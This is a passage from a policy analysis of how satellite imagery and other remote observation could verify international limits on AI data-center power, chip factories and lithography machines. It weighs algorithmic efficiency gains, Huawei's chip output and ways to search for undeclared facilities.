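| Ho's 2026 guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 0.9 |
| MIRI | 60-fold | None | 0.5 |

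The ranges are wide because developers rarely publish how much computation they used, which leaves few models to compare. Ho gives an example of how misleading an estimate from too few models can be. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training computation. Extrapolating from that pair would give an efficiency gain of more than 200 million-fold a year. Ho also concedes that the 2024 study treated all developers as equally skilled at any given time, which the economist Parker Whitfill argues may have made its estimate far too high.

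The disagreement between these estimates matters less for a power cap than it seems. Even at the lowest estimate in the table, a capability that requires one gigawatt would fit in 100 megawatts after about two years. A cap would last much longer only if algorithmic progress nearly stopped.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues give a reason to think it might slow a good deal. They took a small Transformer, the type of model behind nearly all current language models, and removed improvements one at a time to measure how much more computation it needed without each. Most of the improvements saved less than half of the computation. Together, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, whereas the 2024 study had implied gains of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

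The team then trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation, from 7.9-fold at an easy performance target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extending those trends to 1.3 × 10²² operations, which was typical of notable models in 2023 but not of the most advanced ones, gives a total gain of 3,360-fold. Most of that gain comes from the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, both of which help more at larger scale. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had considered such scale-dependent gains and judged them negligible.

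If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the measured progress came from applying more computation to a few good ideas. A cap would limit that computation, so it would slow the gains as well. The measured rate also depends heavily on the baseline. The efficiency of the newest designs appears to grow 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but the same designs have a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary Transformer. Negotiators would need to know how fast developers are improving on today's methods, and a trend measured from 2012 is a poor guide to that.

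The evidence is still thin. The experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ operations, but the conclusions concern budgets more than ten thousand times larger. The experiments also did not cover improvements in training data, which Ho thinks may account for most recent progress. Ho points out that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training computation, which is hard to explain if the gains depend on scale.

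Even a site that is small by the standards of a power cap is large enough to benefit from the methods Gundlach and colleagues studied. At Colossus 2's density and a third of peak speed, a 10-megawatt site could perform about 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, some 5,000 times the computing budget at which they estimate the 3,360-fold gain.

### Why a 13-fold fall in price is something else

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest way to reach particular scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, an OpenAI model answered questions from a PhD-level science test with 75 percent accuracy for about 30 cents each. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents each.

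This is the price a customer pays to run a finished model. It leaves out what the developer spent on training, and the two can move in opposite directions. A developer may train a small model for much longer than usual to make it cheaper to run. Prices also fall when competitors appear. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a given performance level falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability. A price drop caused by a shrinking premium doesn't reduce the power needed to train a model.

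*The Price of Progress* tries to separate these causes. It looks only at models that anyone can download and run, where competition should keep profit margins thin, and removes the effect of falling chip prices. The remaining algorithmic gain is about threefold a year, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. That figure is still for the efficiency of running models rather than training them, though it happens to match the 2024 estimate for training.

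The 13-fold row in the erosion table is still worth keeping because it is close to 14-fold, which is Ho's guess of 10-fold for training multiplied by 1.4 for chips.

### Smaller sites and better models

Rising efficiency weakens a fixed power cap in two ways. A capability that takes a gigawatt today will take less power next year, so more companies and governments can reach it, in buildings that are harder to recognize from orbit. A company that stays at one gigawatt can also train a better model every year.

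Which of these matters more depends on what the governments fear. If they fear a particular ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, they need to know how soon a small site could produce a model that has it, which the erosion table shows. If they fear whatever the most advanced model can do, they need to know how fast the best model under the cap improves.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, allows a rough estimate of how capability rises with effective computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates from Epoch AI's data that the score rises about 6.5 points each time effective computation grows 2.7-fold, so a tenfold increase adds about 15 points. For comparison, OpenAI's o1-mini of September 2024 and its o3 of April 2025 are about 10 points apart.

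points gained per year under a fixed cap = 6.5 × ln g

This gives about 2 points a year if g is 1.4, 9 if it is 4, and 17 if it is 13. Without a cap, power would grow too. According to Epoch AI, the record power for a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year. If that rate continued and g were 4, the combined growth would be 9.2-fold a year, which gives about 14 points a year.

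The best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. The match with the prediction is encouraging but may be partly luck. Epoch AI also estimates that training computation has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, and multiplying that by a 3-fold algorithmic gain would predict almost 18 points a year.

If the 4-fold figure is about right, a fixed cap would slow progress at the largest sites from 14 points a year to 9. After three years, developers would have made a little less than two years' worth of uncapped progress. Some governments may think this delay is worthwhile, but the cap would not keep AI at any particular level.

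### Copying a larger model, and computing for longer

Distillation reproduces an existing capability with less computation. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, so the small model doesn't have to learn everything from raw data. Ho recounts that an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance with about 3 percent of the training computation. That more than thirtyfold reduction in one step equals about two and a half years of progress at fourfold a year.

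Distillation mostly helps followers. Someone has to train the larger model first, so copying it does little to raise the best capability under the cap. But very capable models would already exist when an agreement took effect, and anyone with access to one could use it as a teacher. The forecast for small sites is therefore too slow for any capability that already exists somewhere.

Running a finished model takes even less equipment, and some models can run on a desktop computer, where a power cap has no effect. In 2025, the best downloadable models that fit on a single consumer graphics chip trailed the leading models by a year or less on several measures, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

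Developers can also improve results by using more computation when a model answers a question, as they do with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Ho and Arden Berg estimated in 2025 that the shift to such models improved performance on some science and mathematics tests about as much as a tenfold increase in training computation would. At a g of 4, that equals 1.7 years of progress. Daley gives this as one reason training computation can't serve permanently as a measure of capability.

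A power cap at least covers this kind of computing, which a limit on training runs would miss, because the cap applies to everything in the building. But the operator decides how to divide the power. A site that normally answers a million people at once could instead work on a thousand difficult problems, with a thousand times as much computation for each. The operator could also send separate problems to separate sites, which would hardly need to communicate.

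Hardware for running models is improving quickly as well. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The measure of agent capacity includes memory and communication between chips, which operations per second leave out. Each unit of raw computing capacity therefore supported almost 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier, a gain that the erosion model does not include.

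### Would the rate stay constant?

The worked times assume that g stays the same for years, but the cap itself might lower g because researchers need computation to test ideas. In 2024, OpenAI used about 10 percent of its research and development computation for final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The rest went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model.

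A national limit on total power would force companies to choose between running experiments, training models and serving paying customers. A per-site cap would have much less effect, because most experiments are small enough to run at any of a company's sites. It would interfere mainly with the largest experiments, which may be important because some methods look good in small tests and fail in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues warn that the reverse can happen too. Nobody has measured how much progress would slow. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied whether more researchers could make up for less experimental computation, but their results were inconclusive.

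AI systems that do AI research could push g the other way. Cunningham and colleagues work out when this would become self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep accelerating without more researchers or more computation. The condition has three parts:

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × 6.5 > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The paper puts both at about 3-fold a year, so the return is 1. Each additional point on the capabilities index would then have to raise research effort by about 15 percent (1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15).

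To estimate the actual gain, the paper starts from a survey in which Anthropic engineers said AI made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 index points since early 2025, when AI had no clear effect on productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is too high and conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration has not begun, though the gain per point appears to be rising.

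That conclusion depends heavily on the 3-fold estimate of algorithmic progress. With Ho's 10-fold estimate, the return to research would be ln 10 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.1, and the threshold would drop to about 7 percent, below the engineers' 9 percent. But research effort has probably been growing faster than 3-fold recently, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computation going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

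Even fully automated research might run into limits. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing up work and recombining the results could hold back millions of automated researchers. Running those researchers would also require chips, which under a national power limit would leave fewer for their experiments.

If a power cap halved the pace of algorithmic progress, a 3-fold yearly gain would become 1.7-fold, and a capability that initially needed one gigawatt would need only 100 megawatts after 2.6 years. If automated research doubled the pace, the yearly gain would become 9-fold, and that reduction would take 0.9 years. Either way, a review every five years would come too late.

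### Caps that tighten, expire or come up for review

Governments could lower the cap every year to offset efficiency gains. To hold effective computation constant, they would have to divide the cap by g each year. The table starts from one gigawatt and assumes that g is 4.

| Yearly change in the cap | Cap after 3 years | Effective computation after 3 years | Years until the cap reaches 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
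| None | 1,000 MW | 64 times the original | Never |
| Divided by 1.4 | 364 MW | 23 times | 6.8 |
| Halved | 125 MW | 8 times | 3.3 |
| Divided by 4 | 16 MW | Unchanged | 1.7 |

Analysts can recognize sites with some confidence only down to about 50 to 100 megawatts. A cap that fully offset 4-fold gains would fall to 100 megawatts in 1.7 years and to 50 megawatts in 2.2. With 13-fold gains, it would reach those levels in 0.9 and 1.2 years. After that, satellites couldn't check the cap. If the cap offset only better chips, satellites could check it for almost seven years, but by then effective computation at a site right at the limit would have grown more than a thousandfold.

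Because of measurement error, analysts using a single estimate based on cooling equipment can reliably catch a site only when it has about 2.4 times the permitted power. If efficiency improves 4-fold a year, having 2.4 times the power is equivalent to seven to eight months of efficiency gains. A violator could therefore stay that far ahead of a tightening schedule with a fair chance of avoiding an accusation.

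Tightening the cap would also be expensive. A site costs about $38 billion per gigawatt, so few governments would want to tell a company to shut down half of a new one each year. A state that left the agreement could also reinstall the cooling units its companies had removed.

An expiry date is simpler. It commits the parties only for as long as the cap is likely to matter, and forces them to negotiate again. The term would have to be short by the standards of arms control, where the SALT I freeze on missile launchers ran for five years. If the power needed for a fixed capability falls 4-fold a year, it drops from a gigawatt to 63 megawatts in two years and to about one megawatt in five. With a short term, however, companies could put up buildings and order equipment in advance, ready to expand on the day the cap ended.

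A review clause would let the parties adjust the cap to match actual progress. But satellites can't measure algorithmic efficiency, and AI companies hold the best evidence of it. Cunningham and colleagues list how fast it is growing at the leading developers among the biggest unknowns in the field. A government that benefited from a loose cap could dispute every estimate, and published ranges as wide as 2-fold to 50-fold would make that easier. Daley expects this kind of dispute over when better training methods make an agreed threshold obsolete. The parties could reduce the problem by making the cap tighten automatically unless both agreed to stop it, so that a deadlock would not leave the cap unchanged.

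Halving the cap each year for three years and then letting it expire may be the best compromise for satellite monitoring, since the cap would end at 125 megawatts, just above the smallest site analysts can recognize. If g is 4, effective computation at a single site would grow 8-fold over the three years, adding about 13.5 index points, roughly what the best models now gain in one year. If g is 13, it would grow about 275-fold, and the leading models would improve almost as fast as they do today. In both cases, the limit would also have to cover a country's total power, or companies could connect more 125-megawatt sites.

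## Limits on chip factories and lithography machines

A cap on data centers' power weakens every year as chips improve. These chips come from a small number of very large factories, which governments could also limit. Satellites can easily photograph a chip factory, but the images can't show which chips it makes, how many of them work, or which machines are inside. A freeze on new factories would also act slowly, because existing chips would stay in use and existing factories would keep running.

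### From wafer to AI chip

Chip production starts in a wafer factory, often called a fab, where machines build up circuits layer by layer on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Workers then cut the wafers into small pieces called dies. Lithography machines print the pattern of each layer with light. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose very short wavelength lets them print very fine lines. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light. They can print almost as finely by exposing the same layer several times, but this is slower, costlier and riskier.

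An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory dies. Memory companies make it in their own factories, and a packaging plant then mounts it beside the computing dies, which do the arithmetic. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, combines two large computing dies with eight stacks of memory, according to Epoch AI.

A shortage at any stage of production limits the number of finished chips. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is currently limited most by its supply of memory. If an agreement froze only the factories that make computing dies, Huawei's output could therefore keep growing as its memory supply improved.

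### What an advanced factory looks like

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. It has estimated that the first three factories on the site will cost more than $65 billion. The site covers about 4.5 square kilometers, or 45,000 pixels in a free Sentinel-2 image. A large factory of this kind draws roughly 100 megawatts day and night, as much as a sizable data center.

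A project that big is hard to hide, and satellites can photograph it many times during its three years of construction. Telling a chip factory from a data center could be harder, since both have chillers, backup generators and a substation. The large gas tanks, water treatment and exhaust-cleaning equipment that a chip factory also needs should help an analyst tell them apart. There seems to be no published test of how reliably analysts can do this.

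### The Guanlan factories

The best-known case is a group of three factories in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen in southern China. Asia Business Daily's *Building an 'AI Supply Chain' in Shenzhen with Equipment, Design, and Production* reports that in May 2025 the Financial Times compared satellite images from 2022 and April 2025, which showed that a huge complex had gone up quickly. The three factories share a distinctive style, according to OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei’s advanced chip production line in China*.

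Most of the other information came from people. The newspaper found that Huawei was the key player behind all three sites by relying on several people familiar with the matter and on visits near the sites. heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer* adds that one of them is reportedly Huawei's own plant for smartphone processors and AI chips, and that rumors had emerged in 2023. The images seem to have confirmed a project that outsiders already suspected.

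Even with help from insiders, outsiders disagree about who owns which factory. Two of the three factories reportedly belong to SiCarrier, which makes chip equipment, and SwaySure, a state-owned memory company also known as SWX. But sources told DIGITIMES that the factory the Financial Times attributed to Huawei was probably SWX's. Satellite analysis by The Elec, a Korean trade publication, suggested that SWX runs three factories. One of these reportedly uses only Chinese equipment from SiCarrier, a detail that can't have come from satellite images.

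The dispute would matter under an agreement that treated memory factories differently from processor factories. The images are much better evidence of timing. Construction began in 2022, and the first reports that a plant was operating came in 2025, so a government watching the district would have had years of warning.

### Four possible limits

The table applies the three tests for remote verification to four limits that governments might consider.

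| Limit | Visible from outside? | Distinguishable from what is permitted? | Visible in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new advanced factories | Yes | Only if the ban covers ordinary factories too | Yes, usually years ahead |
| No expansion of existing factories | New buildings, yes; new machines, no | Only for new buildings | Yes, for new buildings |
| Cap on output | No | No | No |
| Cap on advanced lithography machines | No | No | No |

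A ban on new advanced chip factories would be hard to verify remotely, because a factory's roof and chillers don't show which manufacturing process it runs. Processes differ widely in how advanced they are. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has one that fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, and the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits about twice as many. A factory can also change processes after it opens, since manufacturers can get finer patterns from older lithography machines by repeating exposures.

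If two governments relied only on satellites to verify a limit on AI chip production, they would have to ban every new wafer factory above a certain size, including those for memory. The ban would also block large new factories for the chips in cars and washing machines, which is a serious drawback. Exempting those factories would require inspections, because satellite images can't show which chips a factory makes.

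A ban on expansion works well against new factories but badly against changes inside existing ones. Companies sometimes finish the shell of a factory long before they buy the equipment, so a factory with spare floor space could add machines for years. An owner can also switch production from ordinary chips to AI chips. CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, devotes about 9 percent of its wafers to high-bandwidth memory in 2026, and Epoch AI expects that share to pass 30 percent by 2030. Even without a new building, that switch would more than triple the wafers CXMT has for AI memory.

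The parties could also freeze packaging plants, but these are harder to define. China has a large packaging industry that serves all kinds of electronics, and a satellite can't show which plants handle AI chips.

### Why wafers don't give the number of chips

Nobody can count finished chips from orbit, since Nvidia's entire output for a year fits into ordinary trucks and aircraft. An observer might hope to estimate output from the size of the factory instead. But the number of working chips depends on the yield, which is the share of dies without a fatal defect. If defects fall randomly across the wafer, the yield is approximately

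yield = e^(−defects per square centimeter × die area)

Epoch AI considers a factory that gets a 70 percent yield on a phone chip of 137 square millimeters. That implies about 0.26 defects per square centimeter. The same factory would do far worse with a large AI die of 800 square millimeters:

e^(−0.26 × 1.37) ≈ 70%

e^(−0.26 × 8) ≈ 12%

If engineers halved the number of defects, the yield for the large die would rise to about 35 percent. The factory would then produce almost three times as many working AI dies from the same wafers, but would look the same from outside. Yields vary this much in practice. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) gives reported yields of below 50 percent for SMIC and 90 percent for TSMC.

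Verifying a cap on output would therefore require factory records or inspectors. Even under a freeze on factories, output could still grow, because yields usually improve as a process matures.

### How suppliers track lithography machines

Advanced lithography machines are easy to track without remote observation because almost all of them come from one Dutch company, ASML. An EUV machine weighs well over 100 tonnes, costs roughly $200 million and travels in dozens of freight containers. ASML sells a few dozen a year. Its engineers install each one at the customer's factory and service it afterward, so the company knows where practically all of them are. The Dutch government learns about exports from license applications and customs declarations.

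Lithography machines are probably the best-tracked equipment in the AI supply chain, but satellites contribute almost nothing to tracking them. A shipping container holding part of one looks like any other, and the machines operate indoors. Customs data aren't remote observation, because a government can get them only from whoever keeps the records.

The export records also belong to third countries, so China would have to trust Dutch figures to check a limit on American factories. A treaty between the United States and China would not bind Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of its advanced chips, or South Korea, home to two of the three companies that supply Nvidia's high-bandwidth memory. Satellites can photograph factories in both places as easily as in China, but only the Taiwanese and South Korean governments could agree to stop building them there.

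Smugglers also get around trade controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of AI chips into China through 2025. An EUV machine would be much harder to smuggle than a box of chips, though its parts would be easier to smuggle than the whole machine.

### China's own machines

In December 2025, Reuters reported that China had built a prototype EUV machine in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen. Jacobs writes in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* that the team finished it in early 2025 with help from former ASML engineers, and that it takes up nearly an entire factory floor. The builders got some parts from older ASML machines on the secondary market, according to StratNews Global's *China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ Targets Semiconductors*.

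According to Asia Times's account of the Reuters report, the prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The Chinese government was aiming for chips in 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. In a 2026 analysis, Epoch AI expects China's efforts to succeed only after 2030.

The most important fact for verification is that people with inside knowledge revealed this machine. It had stayed out of the news for most of a year, even though it was one of the largest and most sought-after pieces of equipment in the industry. Intelligence agencies may have known earlier. Still, a cap on EUV machines that relied on ASML's records would miss every machine that ASML didn't build.

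Huawei is also paying Chinese companies to develop lithography machines and getting factories such as SMIC's to use them, according to The Next Web's *China’s answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports*. The main model has projection lenses from Zeiss, a German company that says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. The machine probably uses deep ultraviolet light, because extreme ultraviolet light needs mirrors instead of lenses. If the report is right, a supplier can't be sure where its products end up even if it sells them to only one customer.

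A cap on EUV machines would do little to restrict Huawei's current chips, because SMIC makes them with older deep ultraviolet machines. Extending the cap to those machines would make it more effective but much harder to enforce, since factories worldwide use them to make ordinary chips.

Huawei is also trying to get around the limits of its lithography by stacking layers of circuits vertically, which fits more transistors on each square millimeter without finer printing. Huawei reports that this increased density by 54 percent in a 2026 phone chip. Its AI chips won't use the method until 2030, according to its roadmap, and large, hot dies are much harder to stack than small ones.

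### What is known about Huawei's output

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and that Nvidia will produce about 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so the difference in computing capacity is far larger: 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Epoch AI made the Huawei estimate by adding up the memory Huawei can get.

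| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign stacks, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

About a third of these chips depend on foreign memory, so photographs of Chinese factories would be a poor basis for estimating the total. They would also miss computing dies made abroad. McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Some of these went through Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company.

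Estimates of Huawei's output have also differed widely. For 2025, McGuire cites a US government figure of 200,000 chips and an estimate of 300,000 to 400,000 from people familiar with Huawei's plans. McGuire deliberately assumed a higher figure, 800,000, which Epoch AI now considers the most likely. Analysts with access to trade data, company filings and insiders have differed by a factor of four, which suggests that satellites alone would not produce better estimates.

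A factory freeze would affect the two countries unequally. Chinese memory production is small but growing fast. Epoch AI uses an outside estimate that CXMT's monthly supply of wafers for high-bandwidth memory will rise from 30,000 at the end of 2026 to 100,000 two years later. In an optimistic scenario, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. A freeze that also covered memory factories would prevent much of that growth, while Nvidia's suppliers kept a far higher level of output. China would therefore have good reason to refuse unless it got something in return.

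### How long computing capacity would keep growing

A factory freeze stops the growth of factories, but existing ones keep adding to the world's stock of chips. To calculate how long the stock would keep growing, an analyst needs its current size and the rate of chip production.

Companies had sold AI chips worth about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. In the last quarter of that year Nvidia shipped 2.96 million, or 65.5 percent of the total for the main manufacturers, as Voronoi's *Ranked* shows. The total was therefore about 4.5 million. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued through 2026, the figures in millions of H100-equivalents are:

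shipped in 2026 ≈ 5.7 + 7.1 + 9.0 + 11.3 ≈ 33

stock at the end of 2026 ≈ 20 + 33 = 53

output at the end of 2026 ≈ 4 × 11.3 ≈ 45 a year

These numbers fit other evidence reasonably well. Nvidia's estimated 23 million would be about 70 percent of the year's shipments. The stock would have grown 2.65-fold in a year, close to Epoch AI's separate estimate of 2.6-fold growth in computing capacity.

Suppose a freeze starts at the end of 2026 and holds output at exactly 45 million a year. The stock doubles when the factories have produced another 53 million:

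53 ÷ 45 ≈ 1.2 years, or 14 months

Assuming constant output overstates the effect of a freeze, because engineers would keep improving designs, processes and yields. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped 65 percent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their total computing capacity doubled. Each chip was about 1.2 times as powerful on average, although some of that gain may have come from using more silicon per chip. The middle column of the table assumes that frozen factories deliver 1.4 times as much computing capacity each year as the year before. That figure is illustrative and comes from the rate at which chips become more energy-efficient.

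| Years after the freeze | Constant output | Output grows 1.4-fold a year | No freeze, output grows 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53 million | 53 million | 53 million |
| 1 | 98 million | 106 million | 127 million |
| 3 | 188 million | 286 million | 771 million |
| 5 | 278 million | 639 million | 4,800 million |

After one year, the stock would be less than a quarter smaller than it would be without the freeze. After three years, it would be 63 to 76 percent smaller. The last figure in the right-hand column is unrealistic because the industry would probably run short of electricity or money first. The freeze's effect after five years is therefore smaller than the table implies.

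The table also ignores chips that wear out. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* leaves retirements out of its totals because most chips are new. That is reasonable while sales are growing quickly, but retirements would eventually matter under a long freeze. If chips last five years and output stays constant, the stock stops growing after five years at 5 × 45 = 225 million H100-equivalents, a little over four times its starting size. If chips last longer, the stock grows for longer and reaches a higher level.

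Most of Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips could be about 1.5 times too high or too low. The 14-month figure is less uncertain because it depends only on the ratio of stock to output, so an error that affected both equally would cancel out.

Exemptions could change the result more than measurement errors could. Suppose the parties let companies finish factories they had already started, so output kept growing 2.5-fold a year for two more years before leveling off. The stock would then reach about 590 million after three years, compared with 188 million under an immediate freeze. Since a factory takes about three years to build, a government would have to decide what to do with many unfinished ones, each of which might already have cost billions of dollars.

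Even if every chip factory closed, the stock of AI chips in use could keep growing for about eight months after the last wafer entered production. Epoch AI assumes five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the AI chip that uses it, and about three more months before the chip starts work in a data center.

New chips also need electricity and a building. If they used as much power per H100-equivalent as Colossus 2, 45 million H100-equivalents would need about 37 gigawatts of IT power, roughly as much as all the world's AI data centers had in December 2026. Newer chips will need less, but a moratorium on large data centers would probably still restrict computing capacity sooner than a factory freeze would. The factory freeze would become more useful later, by limiting the new chips that owners could install in existing data centers.

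## Finding facilities that nobody has declared

An undeclared facility is a data center or chip factory that a state has not disclosed although an agreement requires it to. A government can obey a limit at every data center it declares while breaking it at an undeclared one. Ruling out undeclared facilities requires searching a whole country rather than measuring something at a known site, and a search that finds nothing may have missed one.

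Harack, Trager and colleagues describe this as an asymmetric burden of proof in *Verification for International AI Governance*. A government can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, but has no comparably simple way to prove it lacks one.

### Why a low cap needs a better search

How much a hidden data center matters depends on what the agreement allows. Suppose a state secretly runs a 200-megawatt site. Under a one-gigawatt cap per site, the state gains little, because its companies could have openly built a site five times as large. Under a 50-megawatt cap, the same site is four times the size of the largest legal one. Lowering the cap therefore makes smaller hidden sites worth having, and smaller sites are harder to find.

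*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking declared computing from ruling out undeclared computing. It argues that a verification scheme is only about as strong as its weakest part, since a state that wants to cheat will do it where observers are least likely to notice. Better power estimates for declared sites would therefore do little to help verify a low cap if observers couldn't find the hidden ones. If a cap started at one gigawatt and halved every year, hidden sites would be a small problem at first but a large one after three years, when the cap reached 125 megawatts.

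### Can a large site stay secret?

Epoch AI argues that gigawatt-scale data centers are very hard to keep secret. Building one takes thousands of workers from several organizations, its cooling equipment is outdoors, and it needs about as much electricity as Seattle. Epoch AI therefore calls the common comparison between AI development and the Manhattan Project "somewhat inapt". But its examples are commercial projects whose owners had little reason to hide them, and a government that wanted secrecy would behave differently.

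A large workforce makes leaks likely, but a leak isn't remote observation and may not come in time. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. Soviet spies learned of it early, but the American public found out only in 1945. Smaller projects also leave fewer signs of a workforce for satellites to photograph. At Abilene's ratio of 3,000 workers to 1.2 gigawatts, a 50-megawatt site would need about 125 workers, which is unremarkable for a building site.

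Cooling is the strongest part of the argument that remote observation can find undeclared facilities, because a data center can't avoid releasing a gigawatt of heat. Epoch AI says there is a "good chance" that a building with many giant chillers next to it is a data center. This helps an analyst who is already looking at the right building, but it helps less if the government has chosen a design with inconspicuous cooling, like Amazon's.

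A one-gigawatt load would be too small to notice in China's national electricity statistics, so an observer would have to spot the new power plant or transmission lines near the site. Harack and colleagues think data on a country's grid could reveal undisclosed data centers, but they note that governments consider such data sensitive.

Epoch AI's argument is convincing for a gigawatt site, especially one that a state builds in a hurry. It is much weaker for a 50-megawatt site, because the workforce, cooling and power supply are normal for heavy industry.

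### Building underground

Baker and colleagues mention that a state might hide a data center underground or under water, or disguise it as another kind of facility. They expect this to cost more and to involve more accomplices, any of whom might reveal it. For example, few companies have experience with underwater data centers, so foreign intelligence services could watch the people who work for them.

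They don't estimate the extra cost, but the amount of digging for an underground site can be roughly calculated. At Colossus 1's density of about 4 kilowatts per square meter, a 100-megawatt data center needs 25,000 square meters of floor. If the space is 6 meters high, workers would have to remove 150,000 cubic meters of earth, about as much as for 136 Minuteman silos. A 6-megawatt site would require removing only about 9,000 cubic meters, as much as for about eight silos.

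An underground data center has to release its heat at the surface, however deep it is, so satellites would have a good chance of recording the construction of a large site. Working out what it was for would be harder, since governments also dig for mines, railways and military bunkers. There seems to be no published test of whether analysts can recognize an underground data center.

### How much analysts have already found

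The best public measure of what outsiders know is the share of the world's AI computing capacity that Epoch AI's database covers. 404 Media reported that this share was about 15 percent in November 2025. A year later, Epoch AI estimated it at 46 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. World capacity grew about 2.6-fold in a year, so the capacity in the database must have grown roughly eightfold, partly from added sites and partly from new buildings at sites already listed.

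The 46 percent figure mainly shows that outsiders haven't completely mapped even the undisguised data centers. It isn't the chance of finding a hidden site. Much of the missing capacity is probably in older or smaller buildings that nobody tried to hide, whereas a secret site would have none of the publicity that led Epoch AI to many of the sites it lists.

AI data centers may have roughly 34 gigawatts of IT power worldwide. Epoch AI's list leaves out about 18 gigawatts of that, though the figure could be anywhere from 4 to 37. Epoch AI warns that many data centers below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of computing capacity. If all the missing power were in 50-megawatt sites, there would be almost 370 of them.

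Epoch AI can estimate its coverage only because it also tracks chip sales. It compares the total computing capacity that manufacturers have sold with the capacity it has located. An observer with only satellite images could count the data centers they had found but could not tell what share of the total those were.

### What a state agency could add

Epoch AI mostly looks in places it has learned about from news and documents, but an intelligence agency could search a whole country. The Federation of American Scientists puts the price of commercial images at $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. At the lowest price, covering China's 9.6 million square kilometers once would cost about $144 million. A major government could afford that, even without using its own satellites. Examining the images would be harder than buying them, because at 30-centimeter resolution they would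 contain more than 100 trillion pixels.

An agency would also have years of archived images showing when a building appeared and what stood there before. And it would have spies, hackers and intercepted communications. Baker and colleagues list these intelligence activities among their six main ways of verifying an AI agreement, but treat satellite images as a supplement that a determined state could clearly get around. They note that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

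Evidence from spies is hard to use in public because a government that reveals what it knows may also reveal how it found out, a problem Harack and colleagues describe as a "disclosure dilemma". Satellite images, especially commercial ones, are easier to publish.

Harack and colleagues conclude that methods needing no cooperation can't by themselves verify detailed rules on AI development, though they can deter a state from leaving sites undeclared. Both groups address a harder problem than enforcing a ban on gigawatt sites. Baker and colleagues want to detect the use of a few thousand chips over several months, and Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers can train models across many small data centers with little loss. Their doubts about satellite images therefore apply mostly to rules with low thresholds.

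### Automated image search

People can't examine every building in a large country, so a computer would have to do the initial search. The Federation of American Scientists calls automated detection of data centers "primarily conceptual at present". A program would need many example images and a reliable way to tell data centers from other industrial buildings. Epoch AI's database has only 99 sites, most of them American. A program trained on those might do worse in China, where substations are often indoors.

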